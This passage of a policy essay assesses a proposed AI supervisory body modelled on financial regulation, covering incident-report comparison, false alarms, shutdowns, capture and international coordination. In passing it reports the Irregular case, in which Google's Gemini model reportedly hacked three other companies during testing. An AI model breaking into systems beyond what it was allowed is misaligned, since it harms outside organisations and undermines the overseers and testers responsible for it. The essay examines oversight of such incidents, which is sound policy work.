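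With the body, Cedar would learn of the danger on Friday instead of after an attack. The body's main contribution would be comparing the two reports that day, since nobody else had both. Mehta's system would issue a warning because the same technique had worked against two developers within a short period. The body could then make Cedar switch off its agent's access to passwords until Cedar had a fix.

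The Irregular case shows how much of this happens now. In late July, Irregular told the developers involved about the break-ins in May. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July, OpenAI and Meta followed in early August, and Google confirmed its own only on September 18. Google had not thought public disclosure was necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). In early August, Irregular called the incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients had been affected, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

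For weeks, a private testing company probably knew more about the whole problem than any regulator or any of its clients. A body with power over testers could have demanded a list of affected clients and told other testing firms to check their settings. It would not have prevented the break-ins in May. It also would not have helped the four developers much in August, because Irregular had already told them about the problem.

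The body would also get false alarms. Suppose each of five developers reports one weakness a week, and there are 50 equally common kinds. By chance alone, at least two developers would report the same kind in about 19% of weeks, or nearly ten times a year. In practice some kinds are more common than others, so there would be even more chance matches. The body should therefore respond to a match first with a quick, easy test at the other developers. It should restrict a product only if the test finds the flaw, or if the possible harm is too serious to wait for the test.

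### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

A financial supervisor can check one company's accounts against another's, because a loan on a bank's books is also a debt on the borrower's. AI has nothing equivalent. Mehta acknowledges that capability does not appear on a balance sheet and that no market continually prices a developer's risk. A regulator could compare a developer's reported computing power with its cloud provider's bills, or its supplier list with its suppliers' client lists. These checks would show whether the developer had reported its resources honestly, but not whether its model was dangerous.

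This is a serious limit, though financial risk is also harder to measure than it looks, because companies can keep risks off their balance sheets. Supervisors need measurements good enough to prompt the right questions, and testing each model directly may reveal shared weaknesses better than any ratio.

A bigger difference is that AI has no lender of last resort. In 2008 and 2020, the Federal Reserve could stop a run by lending money, but money can't recall a stolen model or undo an attack on a power grid. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar point about bank capital. It works because it is in the same unit as the losses it covers and because later income can make up for a financial loss, but it has no counterpart for irreversible harm.

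The nuclear industry offers a partial substitute. Kierans and colleagues describe an American law that caps a nuclear operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, so victims can get compensation quickly. A similar fund for AI could pay for some of the damage but would not contain it. In an emergency, a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer at once, a tool that banks lack. This does not work for models people have already downloaded, and a sudden shutdown could do harm if hospitals or banks depended on the model. An AI body would therefore have to rely much more on prevention than the Federal Reserve does, and to practice shutdowns before it needed one.

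Mehta takes seriously the objection that his measures could create false assurance. A compute-at-risk of 6.4 × 10^25 looks precise, but it is the product of two rough judgments and a reported figure. Customers might trust a model more because it had passed the tests, and a developer might stop looking for problems once it had logged enough testing hours. Financial tools may also be a poor fit for some dangers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that regulators designed these tools for human failures, not for failures that emerge when AI agents interact. Mehta answers that he would treat the measures as estimates to test and correct. That justifies running a pilot but not letting companies advertise their scores. The body should publish its ranges and the failures its tests missed, and avoid declaring any model safe.

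Industry could also capture the body. Developers employ most of the experts and could hire the body's staff, and complicated rules might favor large companies that can afford to comply. Mehta proposes making officials wait before taking jobs at developers, disclosing their private meetings, and reserving the heaviest requirements for the largest companies.

The opposite danger is that a government uses the body against developers it dislikes. Officials could demand secret access to models in the name of safety, or punish a company for its political views. Mehta would limit what the government could do with the reports, allow appeals to the courts, and make the law expire unless Congress renewed it. But an expiry date would give the industry a fixed time to lobby against the body, and a hostile Congress could end it by not renewing the law. Limits on the use of the data and quick access to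 the courts seem safer, because they restrain officials without putting the body's survival in question every few years.

A national body can't regulate developers in other countries. Mehta points to Basel, where an international committee sets bank standards and each country enforces its own version. He thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a great deal. But Basel took decades, and banks had a strong reason to cooperate because they wanted to do business in one another's countries, whereas an AI developer can publish a model on the internet without opening an office abroad.

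A national body could still do something about foreign models. If Alder's weakness also affected a model that a Chinese developer had released for anyone to download, American officials could test that model the same weekend and warn its developer and the companies using it. They could not make the developer repair the model, and even if it did, users who had already downloaded a copy might never install the new version.
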